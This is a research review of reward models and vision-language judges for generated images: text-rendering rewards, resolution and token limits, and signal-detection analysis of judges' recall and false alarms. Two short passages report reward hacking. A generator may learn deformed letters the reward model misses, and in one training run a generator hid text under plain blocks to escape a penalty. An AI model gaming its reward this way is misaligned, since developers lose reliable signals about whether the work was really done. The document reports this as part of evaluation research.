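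*Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (2026) points out that rewards based on transcripts also treat each Chinese character as a single unit, so a nearly correct character and a badly wrong one can earn the same score. The paper's alternative reward reads the components inside each character and gives partial credit for them.

### Better text, mostly by TextPecker's own count

Zhu and colleagues trained each of three generators twice, once with an ordinary text-recognition reward and once with TextPecker's. The table shows the results on GenTextEval, their collection of prompts from several benchmarks. "Deformed" is the average share of characters that TextPecker flagged, and "text match" is its semantic score multiplied by 100.

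| Generator | Measure | Untrained | Text-recognition reward | TextPecker reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium, English | Deformed (%) | 32.9 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| | Text match | 26.5 | 46.2 | 50.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev, English | Deformed (%) | 32.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| | Text match | 33.6 | 60.2 | 71.9 |
| Qwen-Image, English | Deformed (%) | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| | Text match | 72.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | Deformed (%) | 6.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
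| | Text match | 81.0 | 87.4 | 89.7 |

The ordinary reward detects a deformed letter only when the damage is severe enough to make the transcript wrong, but it still removed most of the deformed English letters. TextPecker's reward then halved the remaining deformed letters in FLUX and made a smaller difference in English text from Qwen-Image. In Chinese, where readers correct more deformed characters as they read, the ordinary reward left most of them in place.

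About a third of the improvement in FLUX's text match came from changing how the reward compares words, rather than from noticing deformed letters. Zhu and colleagues changed the reward one step at a time. Pairing up words, while keeping the ordinary text reader, raised the score from 60.2 to 64.4. Switching to TextPecker's transcripts raised it to 70.2, and adding the structural score raised it to 71.9. A developer with only an ordinary text reader could therefore still get the gain from pairing up words.

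Some results on other benchmarks were mixed. CVTG-2K tests whether a model can render several separate pieces of text in one image. SD3.5 trained with TextPecker's reward had higher word accuracy than the version trained with the ordinary reward, 59.6% to 51.3%, according to the benchmark's own recognition system. But it scored lower on TextPecker's text match, 59.3 to 67.1. FLUX also had mixed results on a benchmark of long texts, where the benchmark's score rose from 73.6 to 81.1 but TextPecker's text match fell from 70.7 to 67.2.

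Zhu and colleagues attribute the SD3.5 result to ordinary recognition overrating text with structural flaws. That explanation doesn't fit well, because TextPecker found almost the same share of deformed characters in both versions' images (5.7% and 5.6%). Extra or repeated words, which TextPecker's semantic score penalizes, might explain the difference better, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

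A more serious problem is that TextPecker supplied both the reward and most of the measurements. A generator trained to raise TextPecker's score may learn to draw deformed letters that TextPecker misses. The benchmarks' original scores, which come from other readers, mostly improved too, but those readers can't detect deformed letters. Neither set of scores is therefore independent evidence that the letters became better formed.

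### What other checkers and people found

Chen and colleagues provide a more independent check. They trained Qwen-Image with different rewards and used TextVerifier to measure the share of requested Chinese characters that came out right. It was 81.2% before training and 82.2% after training with a reward based only on recognition. With TextPecker's reward it was 91.9%, slightly higher than the 91.5% from the team's own reward. Because TextVerifier is a separate model that works differently, this is good evidence that TextPecker's reward improves Chinese characters and that a recognition reward barely does. However, training with TextPecker's reward also made the images less varied and slightly lowered their scores for overall appeal.

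People were less impressed. Hu and colleagues showed ten participants four images at a time, without saying which model had made each one, and asked which had the most accurate text and which had the best-looking text. All four came from a newer version of Qwen-Image, either without further training or after one of three kinds of further training.

| Training | Picked for accuracy (%) | Picked for looks (%) |
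|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 24.8 |
| Text-recognition reward | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| TextPecker reward | 22.5 | 22.7 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 46.8 | 39.4 |

Training with the text-recognition reward improved several automatic scores, including the edit distance on one benchmark, yet people judging text accuracy chose the resulting images less than half as often as the untrained generator's. Images from the generator trained with TextPecker's reward did about as well as the untrained generator's. People picked only one winner out of four, so TextPecker's version may have often come second without this showing in the results. The panel was also small, and the generator already wrote well before training, which left little to improve. But the study provides no evidence that people see the benefit TextPecker's own scores would predict.

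Hu and colleagues' method uses TextDART to score each piece of text separately, then applies the reward or penalty to that part of the image. A garbled subtitle therefore no longer lowers the reward for a well-drawn title. Because the method combines both changes, it is hard to say how much of its lead came from reading the text more accurately and how much from applying rewards to the right part of the image.

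All of these methods remain weak on text that nobody requested. Generators often add labels, street signs and small print unprompted, and a reward based on the requested words has nothing to compare them with. Hu and colleagues wrote 300 prompts that don't ask for any text and used TextDART to score the lettering that appeared, on a scale from 0 to 1. In English, the untrained Qwen-Image scored 0.90 for the form of requested text and 0.25 for unrequested text. Training with the recognition reward or TextPecker's raised the score for unrequested text only to 0.27, while Hu and colleagues' method, which also penalizes deformed extra text, raised it to 0.50.

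Penalizing deformed letters lets a generator cheat in a new way, by leaving letters out. In one of Hu and colleagues' training runs, the generator began covering text with plain blocks. They stopped this by keeping the background closer to what the original generator would have drawn.

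## How much do image resolution and visual token limits hide?

A sixth finger or a broken letter is often only a few pixels wide, so a judge may miss it because too little of it reaches the language model. Many services shrink large images before the model processes them, and the model then condenses the result into a limited number of visual tokens. Most current judges receive every pixel of an ordinary 1,024-pixel picture, so when they miss a defect in one, the cause must come after any shrinking. Shrinking matters more for larger pictures and for reward models that take small inputs to save computation.

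### How many tokens does a hand get?

Suppose each visual token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. An image 1,024 pixels on a side then becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens. For a roughly square part of the image, such as an open hand,

tokens ≈ (width of the part in pixels / 32)²

so a hand 96 pixels wide gets about nine. Shrinking the image shrinks the hand with it:

| Width of the image (pixels) | Tokens for the image | Width of the hand (pixels) | Tokens for the hand |
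|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 96 | 9.0 |
| 768 | 576 | 72 | 5.1 |
| 512 | 256 | 48 | 2.3 |
| 448 | 196 | 42 | 1.7 |

In the smallest version, a finger shrinks from 18 pixels wide to about 8. Two tokens then have to represent the number of fingers, the gaps between them, the bend of each joint, the skin color and whatever is behind the hand. These token counts are approximate because a hand rarely lines up with the grid. At full size, a hand that starts halfway through a token overlaps 16 tokens instead of 9, and several contain mostly background.

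OpenAI's documentation gives the same figure for GPT-6 Astra: a 1,024-pixel square image makes 1,024 patches, without being shrunk. OpenAI bills this as 1,229 tokens, but the extra 20% is a pricing multiplier and adds no detail. At the model's "low" setting, the image has to fit within 512 by 512 pixels, so about two tokens cover the hand.

The 448-pixel case is realistic too. *HPSv3* (2025) describes a reward model, built on a vision-language model, whose developers resized all its training images to 448 by 448 pixels. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.94 with people's preference rankings, so a small input doesn't prevent high overall agreement. But such agreement is weak evidence that a judge notices small defects, as the example of the judge that never notices hands showed.

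### What the services do to a large picture

The next table shows the default limits for several judges and the width at which each would receive a square picture. The limits come from OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *Vision* guide for Claude, and Google's *Media resolution* guide for Gemini.

| Judge | Default limit | 1,024-pixel picture | 2,048-pixel picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30,000 patches; rejects anything larger | 1,024 | 2,048 |
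| GPT-5.4 | 2,048 pixels a side and 2,500 patches | 1,024 | 1,600 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | 768 pixels on the shorter side | 768 | 768 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 pixels a side and 4,784 tokens | 1,024 | 1,932 |
| Earlier Claude models | 1,568 pixels a side and 1,568 tokens | 1,024 | 1,092 |
| Gemini 3 and 4 | 1,120 tokens | Probably 1,024 | Probably 2,048 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 |

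Two of the judges in FOCUS, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, have fairly tight limits on image resolution. Both would receive a 1,024-pixel picture at full resolution, but at 2,048 pixels GPT-5.4 would receive 61% of the pixels and Claude Opus 4.6 only 28%. A developer who compares judges on large pictures is therefore partly comparing their resolution limits.

Gemini's entries are uncertain because Google doesn't say how many pixels a token covers. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) estimated this by printing random five-character codes at ten sizes on plain backgrounds of four sizes and finding how tall the letters had to be for a model to read half the codes. If the letters have to be twice as tall on a larger background, the service has probably halved the image's width. By this measure, Gemini 3.8 Flash keeps roughly 2,300 to 2,600 pixels on the long side at its default setting.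 It still uses at most 1,120 tokens, so each token for a very large image covers a square about 60 to 70 pixels wide. Token counts alone therefore don't show which vendor's model receives more detail.

On the smallest background, 1,024 pixels wide, all seven models in the exam could read half the codes when the capitals were 6 pixels tall or less. To do the same on a background 8,000 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed capitals 12.0 pixels tall instead of 4.2, and Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 13.2 instead of 4.2. Very fine detail in a 1,024-pixel picture can evidently affect a model's answer. But the exam's codes, black on a white label with a red ring around them, are much easier to make out than two fused fingers in a crowd.

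### Three ways to lose a small detail

If a judge fails to use a small detail, the cause could be any of three losses:

| Loss | What happens to the gap between two fingers | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Downscaling | The service averages neighboring pixels, and the gap disappears | The original pixels |
| Encoding | The gap is in the pixels, but the visual tokens don't preserve it | The same pixels, enlarged to fill more tokens |
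| Non-use | The tokens preserve the gap, but the language model answers without using it | A better question, or better training |

Encoding loss is the least obvious of these. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 color values, which the encoder and merger turn into one vector. Training favors keeping information that helps the model describe images and answer questions, which may not include the exact edge of a fingertip. The grid's position also matters. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) attributes some errors to awkwardly placed patch boundaries and notes that a model's answers can change back and forth as the same image is resized.

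### Separating the losses with a second look

*What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigates which loss explains each mistake. It tests three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3) on ordinary visual questions, not on judging generated images. The questions come from the benchmarks V\* and ZoomBench, which mostly cover small objects, and TextVQA, which covers text in photographs.

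The experiment worked in four steps:

1. The model saw the whole image, usually shrunk, and answered a question about a small part of it.
2. If the answer was wrong, the researchers added a crop of the relevant part from the original image. The benchmark supplied its location, so the model didn't have to find it.
3. They kept the mistakes that this crop fixed and a crop of a random region didn't. There were 2,753 of them.
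4. For each one, they left the first look unchanged and tried cheaper kinds of second look.

The second look that needed the least computation reused the visual tokens the model already had for the relevant part of the image. One version gave the model those tokens again beside the full image, and two others gave it those tokens without the background tokens. The next kind isolated the part, either by masking everything around it or by encoding it as a separate crop at the size the model had already seen. Another kind enlarged the part by stretching the shrunken pixels to fill more tokens. This added no information, because every pixel came from the image the model had already received. The second look that needed the most computation used the original crop, which could contain pixels the model had not yet received.

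Every second look had a sham version that applied the same operation to a random region of the same size. Without the shams, a second look might appear to work only because the model got another image or happened to change its answer. The researchers assigned each mistake to the least compute-intensive second look that fixed it when the matching sham didn't.

The table averages the results over the models. A 17-fold reduction in pixels makes an image about a quarter as wide and tall, and a 4-fold reduction makes it half as wide and tall.

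| Benchmark | Reduction in pixels | Reuse (%) | Isolation (%) | Enlargement (%) | New pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 17-fold | 13 | 22 | 42 | 23 |
| | 4-fold | 24 | 29 | 35 | 12 |
| ZoomBench | 17-fold | 12 | 15 | 32 | 41 |
| | 4-fold | 23 | 25 | 29 | 23 |
| TextVQA | 17- to 18-fold | 5 | 10 | 36 | 50 |
| | 4-fold | 17 | 20 | 41 | 23 |

(Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.)

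Even after the heaviest shrinking, at least half of the mistakes could be fixed without new pixels. Enlarging the relevant part of the shrunken image fixed 47 to 73% of them, depending on the model and benchmark, while enlarging a random region fixed 1 to 3%. (These rates are higher than the enlargement shares in the table, which leave out mistakes also fixed by a second look that took less compute.) For example, Qwen2.5-VL couldn't name the color of a purple bag until the researchers enlarged the shrunken pixels, even though the purple was already visible in them. By contrast, the model called a spider on a sail a bird until it received the original pixels.

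### What the second looks imply about each loss

The last column of the table gives an upper bound on downscaling loss, because a better enlargement might have fixed some of those mistakes. Ge and colleagues checked this by varying the magnification. Objects kept getting easier to identify until they were 6 to 12 times their initial width and height, while text stopped getting easier to read at about 4 times. When any magnification was allowed, only 6 to 32% of the mistakes at the 17-fold reduction still required new pixels to fix. Even with the original pixels, doubling a crop's width and height fixed another 8 to 27% of the mistakes on the two object benchmarks, although it added no information.

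Encoding loss is the natural explanation for most of the mistakes that enlargement fixed, but it can't be the whole explanation. Enlargement gives the encoder a bigger object, but it also gives the language model more tokens about that object, which may make the model more likely to use faint evidence. The design doesn't separate these effects. Isolating the object is ambiguous for a similar reason, because removing the background changes both the encoding and what competes for the language model's attention.

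Successful reuse of the old tokens is the clearest sign that a model had evidence it didn't use, since those tokens must have contained the answer. The share of cases where reuse works is a lower bound on unused evidence, because a model may fail to extract a detail even from the right tokens. This may be why Ge and colleagues found much less unused evidence than Veikherman and colleagues, whose probes can detect evidence the language model can't use. Target size may also contribute, since the probes looked at whole objects and Ge and colleagues found that reuse worked more often for larger targets.

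Shrinking a picture from 1,024 to 448 pixels on a side cuts its pixel count about 5-fold. If the results carried over to judging, the 4-fold rows would be the closest guide, and a judge would need the original pixels to catch perhaps an eighth to a quarter of the defects that zooming could reveal. A judge that receives the picture at full resolution can still miss small things. On V\*, the two Qwen models answered 79% and 84% of the questions correctly at full resolution. Adding a crop raised these figures by 15 and 11 points, although the models had already received every pixel in it.

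Judges will probably benefit less. A well-placed crop could fix every mistake in the table, but it couldn't fix most of the mistakes on ZoomBench. The models also knew from the questions what to look for, and the researchers told them where to look. When the models had to choose the region themselves after a 17-fold reduction, their boxes covered the center of the target for only 19 to 62% of the questions. With those boxes, 33 to 78% of the otherwise fixable mistakes remained, whichever kind of second look the models got. Judges that choose their own crops have an even harder search, because nobody tells them which part of the picture is defective.

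### Current models also miss details they receive

Vohra and Xu found a similar pattern in newer commercial models. They asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs, first showing each photograph whole and then adding up to nine overlapping tiles cut from it. On the 304 photographs that Claude received at full size, the tiles still raised accuracy by 12.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.3 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the photographs that Claude's service had shrunk, the gains were 16.8 and 17.2 points. Restoring lost pixels therefore explains some of the improvement but leaves a good deal of it unexplained.

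The researchers also tried to predict when a model would need tiles by calculating whether a detail 16 pixels tall would still be readable after the service processed the photograph. They used tiles or another closer view only if it wouldn't. For Claude and Gemini, this rule left at least 96% of the photographs whole and missed nearly all of the gain. On V\*, the typical target was 36 pixels across its shorter side, yet tiles still raised these models' accuracy by 8 to 18 points. Calculations based on token limits can identify defects that are probably too small to survive processing, but they can't predict whether a model will notice larger ones.

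A model's confidence isn't always a useful warning either. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got wrong with the whole photograph and right with tiles. About half the time, both Claude and Gemini models had answered that they couldn't tell. In the remaining cases, Gemini models always gave their wrong answers with high confidence, while Claude models usually gave theirs with lower confidence. A developer who wants a judge to flag pictures it can't see well enough would need to test whether each model does so reliably.

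### When a smaller picture is easier to read

More pixels don't always help. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* introduces SquintBench, a set of 1,076 images from a content moderation system in which people had hidden text in the coarse structure of a scene. For instance, light and dark areas of a landscape might form large letters that a person can read by squinting or stepping back. Six people scored 98.6 out of 100 at transcribing the text, while models often reported that there was none.

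The researchers then replaced each image with a reduced version, either one-eighth as wide and tall or only 40 by 40 pixels.

| Model | Original image | One-eighth size | 40 by 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

Shrinking the images helped the Qwen and Gemini models a great deal but didn't help GPT-6 Astra, and the smallest images halved Claude's score. *SemVink* (2025) had already reported that shrinking images to between 32 and 128 pixels could expose hidden content. It suggests that large images produce many repetitive tokens, which draw the model's attention to background texture.

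SquintBench tested whether fine texture or the number of tokens was lowering models' scores. Blurring the images without changing the number of tokens raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 26.4 to 39.3. With the input held to 64 tokens, a stronger blur raised it from 29.2 to 67.0. Fine texture therefore causes much of the problem. The number of tokens may also matter, but reducing it removes some texture too, so the experiment couldn't fully separate the two effects.

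In this failure, the encoder loses information even though no pixels are missing. On a set of artificial images, a simple classifier given the encoder's output could detect hidden text almost perfectly but had trouble identifying the characters. Merging neighboring vectors into tokens made almost no difference, so most of the loss happened earlier, inside the encoder. Training only the language model to read such text produced a SquintBench score of 29.3, compared with 71.1 for training only the encoder and 88.6 for training both.

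Giving Qwen3.5-9B a small copy of the image beside the original raised its score on hidden text from 26.5 to 59.0 but lowered its score on questions about diagrams from 86.7 to 52.4. SquintBench tests transcription, so it doesn't show how often judges overlook large-scale defects in generated images, such as a face that appears by accident in a pattern of leaves.

### Does a larger input help a judge catch defects?

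Almost all of this evidence comes from general visual questions and reading tests, and there is much less about defects. *Detecting Text Manipulation in Images using Vision Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing them. It varied the size of the images given to GPT-4o and to TruFor, a specialized forgery detector, and both found altered text more reliably in larger images. The effect was strongest on a set of identity documents, where the traces of editing disappeared at low resolution and TruFor did no better than chance. But detecting forgery is a different task from scoring an image, and a clearly drawn misspelling may leave no such traces.

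Some developers have raised the resolution of the images their reward models score, and others have lowered it. Pinterest enlarged the input of its defect-detecting reward models from 224 by 224 to 416 by 608 pixels to capture finer detail (*Pinterest Canvas*, 2026). *PaCo-RL* (Ping, Jia and colleagues, 2025) instead saved computation by generating training images at half their final width and height. A hand that would cover nine tokens at full size then covers about two when the reward model scores it. The paper reports that this didn't compromise the final results, but the training was for consistency between images and agreement with the prompt. A reward for well-formed fingers could be much more sensitive to image size.

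A larger picture probably won't help judges much with some defects. Enlarging whole pictures barely raised accuracy in the tests by Vo and colleagues, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed most of the faulty Chinese characters from Chen and colleagues even when it was shown them one at a time.

A direct test would show judges the FOCUS pairs at several image sizes and count the misses at each. It would also need the harmless edits, because a judge that receives more detail may change its score more often for differences that don't matter.

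## Do newer judges see more defects, or only report more?

A judge that flags more defects than its predecessor may be better at detecting them, or it may just report defects more readily, even in images that have none. Developers can often make an old judge report more defects by rewording its instructions, so a new judge is worth switching to only if it detects more real defects.

Tests that count false alarms suggest that newer judges both see more defects and report them more readily. The judges of late 2026 are clearly better at checking pictures against prompts. On malformed bodies and letters, judges differ far more in how much they flag than in how well they tell faulty images from sound ones.

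### How a threshold changes recall

Suppose judge A gives every image a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and reports a defect when the score passes a threshold. Images without defects average 40 and defective ones average 55. Within each group, the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Judge B is the same except that it gives defective images an average score of 65.

| Judge | Threshold | Recall (%) | False alarm rate (%) |
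|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 31 | 2 |
| A | 50 | 69 | 16 |
| B | 60 | 69 | 2 |

Lowering A's threshold more than doubles its recall, but also makes it flag many more images without defects. B reaches the same recall without the extra false alarms because it is better at separating defective images from the rest. Recall alone doesn't show which kind of improvement a judge has made.

Signal detection theory measures them separately. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas:

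d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages. It is 1.5 for judge A at either threshold and 2.5 for judge B. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the averages. A judge tends to pass images when c is positive and to flag them when c is negative.

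In a test with equal numbers of sound and defective images, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% accuracy, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%, according to *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026). These conversions assume bell curves of equal width and a threshold at the midpoint. Real judges may not meet these assumptions, so a d′ calculated from one recall figure and one false alarm rate is only an estimate.

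Pairwise tests with one faulty image and one without defects largely avoid the problem. The judge has to pick one of the two, so reporting defects more readily doesn't improve its score.

### Four questions about each defect

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SALART-VQA*, tested whether judges that report a defect have found the right one. Their benchmark, released in June 2026, contains 950 images:

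- 475 have one conspicuous defect. Generators produced 356 of these from ordinary prompts. For the other 119, the researchers had a model repaint a hand, foot or part of a face and kept the results that came out wrong.
- 356 are real photographs with similar content.
- 119 are the generated pictures as they were before the repainting, without the defect.

One picture shows a group of elephants in water, and the elephant on the far left has two trunks. The judge answers four questions about it:

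1. Presence: does the image contain at least one obvious abnormality?
2. Region: which of four named regions contains it, such as the trunk of the elephant on the far left?
3. Box: which of four boxes drawn on the image contains it?
4. Description: which of four statements describes it, such as "the elephant on the far left has an extra trunk"?

The last three questions also offer "none of these." The judge gets each question in a fresh conversation, so its answer to one can't help with another. For real photographs, the right answers are "no" and "none of these." The clean generated images might have other small flaws, so Zhang and colleagues left out the presence question and asked only about the region, box and description. The right answer to all three was "none of these."

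Three people answered the same questions. They got everything right on all of the defective images, 99.5% of the real photographs and 99.2% of the clean generated images. This shows that people can answer the questions, but the scores overstate how reliably people catch defects in general, because the benchmark excluded debatable cases by requiring three reviewers to agree on every item.

### From 5% recall to 99%

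Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models in April 2026, and the table shows six of them. The d′ values are estimates based on the first two columns, with half a false alarm counted for any judge that raised none.

| Judge | Defective images flagged (%) | Real photographs flagged (%) | d′ | All four answers right, defective images (%) | All four answers right, real photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
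| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 49.7 | 2.5 | 53.3 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.3 | 31.7 | 1.6 | 33.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 32.6 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 11.8 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 12.6 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 95.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro missed almost no defects, but it called only 50.3% of the real photographs clean. The smaller Flash Lite missed a sixth of the defects but had far fewer false alarms, which gave it the best balance on the presence question. Their d′ values are nearly equal, so on this question the two models differ mainly in their thresholds for reporting a defect. They differ more clearly on the full set of questions, where Pro identified the region, box and description correctly much more often, so it is better at finding the actual fault.

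Claude Opus 4.6 flagged fewer than half of the defective images, yet its estimated discrimination is at least as good as Gemini's. That ranking is uncertain because Claude raised no false alarms on only 356 photographs, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.8%, which would lower its d′ to 2.3. Still, many of Claude's misses seem to result from a high threshold for reporting defects. GPT-5.4 has both a high threshold and weaker discrimination, and its d′ would fall to 0.7 at the same 0.8% false-alarm rate.

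The wording of the presence question probably contributed to the low recall. The judge is supposed to answer "yes" only if an abnormality stands out more than "minor, weak, or debatable imperfections." A cautious model may apply that instruction strictly and answer "no" even when an image has faults that the reviewers considered obvious.

Real photographs are also an imperfect control, because the instructions tell the judge to treat any image it considers a real photograph as free of artifacts. A judge can therefore answer correctly by recognizing photographs, without checking them for faults. Claude's answers suggest this matters. Claude rejected every suggested region, box and description for 96.3% of the real photographs but only 0.8% of the clean generated images.

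Other judges also reported faults that weren't there. Both Gemini models, both Gemma models and Qwen3.5-397B each made at least one false claim about every clean generated image. GLM-4.6V got everything right on 84.9% of the clean images, but it flagged only 0.4% of the defective ones. These questions probably encourage false claims, because they ask which option best matches the most obvious artifact before offering "none of these." An ordinary scoring instruction doesn't give the judge a list of plausible faults to choose from.

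### Right verdict, wrong fault

A judge that correctly answered "yes" was often wrong about what the defect was or where it was. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report a defect in 0.6% of the defective images. In another 18.9% it reported a defect but chose the wrong description, and in 27.2% it chose the right description but the wrong region or box. These mistakes matter little if a developer only wants to discard bad images, but they matter more if an editing model uses the judge's answer to decide what to repair.

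When asked whether a defect was present, Qwen3.5-35B flagged only 20.6% of the defective images. But it picked the right description from a list for 51.6% of them, when guessing would give about 20%. In most of those cases, it had answered "no" to the presence question about the same image. Some of the improvement came from the list, which showed the model what to check for. But the model could evidently extract more from the image than its yes-or-no answers showed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the presence question measures a "commitment threshold" as well as perception.

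Models might also have guessed the right description from the wording alone. Zhang and colleagues checked this by asking the description question without an image and adding an option to say that no image had been provided. GPT-5.4 chose that option every time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it only 32.1% of the time and otherwise gave one of the ordinary answers. Those answers matched the correct ones on 19.6% of the images, and more than half of the matches were "none of these." The options therefore don't reveal the correct answer.

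### How many misses are reluctance?

Months before SalArt-VQA appeared, Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactLens*, showed that the same model can flag far more defects without any change to its weights. Their system looks for malformed bodies in five steps:

1. It uses a separate specialist prompt for each kind of fault, such as a deformed hand or a missing leg.
2. An object detector finds the hands, faces or people in the image, and the system gives the model a crop of each along with the whole picture.
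3. Each specialist sees ten labeled examples that resemble the image, divided evenly between faulty and sound.
4. A language model writes several versions of the instruction, and the system keeps whichever works best on a validation set.
5. If any specialist flags any crop, the system flags the image.

Burgess and colleagues tested it on five existing benchmarks. About two-thirds of the benchmark images are defective, and with that proportion, false alarm rates can be estimated from the published precision and recall. The table gives the average for each model before and after the change. The false alarm rates and d′ values are rough because they come from averages over all five benchmarks.

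| Model | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Estimated false alarm rate (%) | Estimated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.5 → 86.5 | 80.7 → 76.6 | 7 → 55 | 0.4 → 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.5 → 90.6 | 81.7 → 75.5 | 20 → 61 | 0.7 → 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.4 → 77.8 | 78.9 → 75.2 | 14 → 54 | 0.4 → 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.9 → 37.6 | 64.6 → 78.0 | 1 → 22 | 0.0 → 0.5 |

GPT-4o's recall rose more than sixfold while its precision fell by only about four points. But by the estimate above, the improved system flags over half of the defect-free images, compared with 7% before. Precision is a poor guide to false alarms when most of the images are defective. Even a judge that flagged every image would have a precision of about 68%.

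The model also became better at telling faulty images from sound ones. If only GPT-4o's threshold had changed, falling far enough to produce 55% false alarms, its recall would have reached about 70% instead of 86.5%. With the better discrimination but the original false alarm rate, recall would have been about 30%. Its original high threshold therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the misses that the system recovered.

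Treating an image as defective when any one specialist flags it adds to the false alarms. If ten independent specialists each wrongly flagged 5% of defect-free images, together they would flag about 40%. A developer who can't accept that many false alarms could require stronger evidence from each specialist, but this would lower recall somewhat.

Burgess and colleagues then removed parts of the system and measured the change in F1:

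| Version | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.817 | 0.849 |
| Without labeled examples | 0.358 | 0.800 |
| Without rewritten instructions | 0.819 | 0.846 |
| Specialists only | 0.271 | 0.733 |
| One prompt instead of specialists | 0.742 | 0.834 |
| One plain prompt, no examples or rewriting | 0.173 | 0.579 |

Labeled examples made by far the biggest difference for GPT-4o. Once the models had examples, rewriting the instructions added almost nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed less help, and a single prompt with examples and rewritten instructions did nearly as well as the whole set of specialists. That setup is a reasonable choice for developers who don't want to pay for many calls per image.

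But F1 can't show how much of each gain came from better detection. On benchmarks where two-thirds of the images are defective, flagging every image gives an F1 of about 0.81, roughly the full system's score. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes the same problem in a study of building damage. When a test contains many unsafe buildings, a lower threshold can raise recall, accuracy and F1 even if the model is no better at recognizing them.

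The judge's instructions give more direct evidence of the threshold's effect. When Burgess and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write its own instructions for the task, 96% of them told the judge to flag an image only when confident, and none encouraged it to flag doubtful cases. When they then asked for instructions covering the whole range from cautious to suspicious, the share that encouraged flagging doubtful cases rose to 74%, and average F1 rose from 0.687 to 0.780. A developer who asks a language model to improve a judge's prompt may unknowingly make the judge more reluctant to flag images.

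### When people disagree about the defect

Some of the apparent misses and false alarms come from uncertain labels. Burgess and colleagues had ten people look for deformed hands in 600 images from three of the benchmarks. Against the benchmarks' labels, the majority verdict of the ten had a precision of 0.809, a recall of 0.618 and an F1 of 0.701. Agreement among the ten was also limited, with an average kappa of 0.639. They split evenly on hands that were small, blurred, partly hidden or drawn in an unusual style.

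These people missed over a third of the labeled defects, while those in SalArt-VQA missed none. The difference shows how much the choice of images affects a human baseline. The scores also don't show that the improved models have overtaken people, because the models were scored on all parts of the body while people judged only hands, and because F1 favors a system that flags most images when defects are common.

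Lowering the threshold helped much less with malformed objects, such as a chair with a twisted leg, than with malformed animals. With labeled examples and rewritten instructions, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.230 to 0.364 on objects and from 0.352 to 0.612 on animals. Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed on objects, from 0.401 to 0.403, but rose from 0.488 to 0.676 on animals. This may be because animals have standard bodies, while objects come in so many designs that a judge can learn little from ten examples about what a well-formed one looks like. If so, reluctance to report defects isn't the main reason judges miss malformed objects, and encouraging them to flag more won't fix the problem.

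### Successive versions on the same test

Scores from different benchmarks are little help in comparing a judge with its successor, because the images, instructions and defect-free controls all differ. Only a few comparisons use the same test.

SalArt-VQA includes two generations of Qwen models with reasoning turned on:

| Judge | Defective images flagged (%) | Real photographs flagged (%) | d′ | All four answers right, defective images (%) |
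|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 22.5 | 10.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.6 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 7.8 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 12.6 |

Both Qwen3.5 models show better detection. The smaller one raised almost two-thirds fewer false alarms than its predecessor and identified the actual fault four times as often. Recall alone would miss this improvement, because the model flagged slightly fewer defects. The larger model flagged many more defects with hardly any more false alarms, although some of its gain may come from its size.

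OpenAI's older models showed no such progress. Without the extra prompts and examples, GPT-5 scored about the same as GPT-4o on the benchmarks in ArtifactLens.

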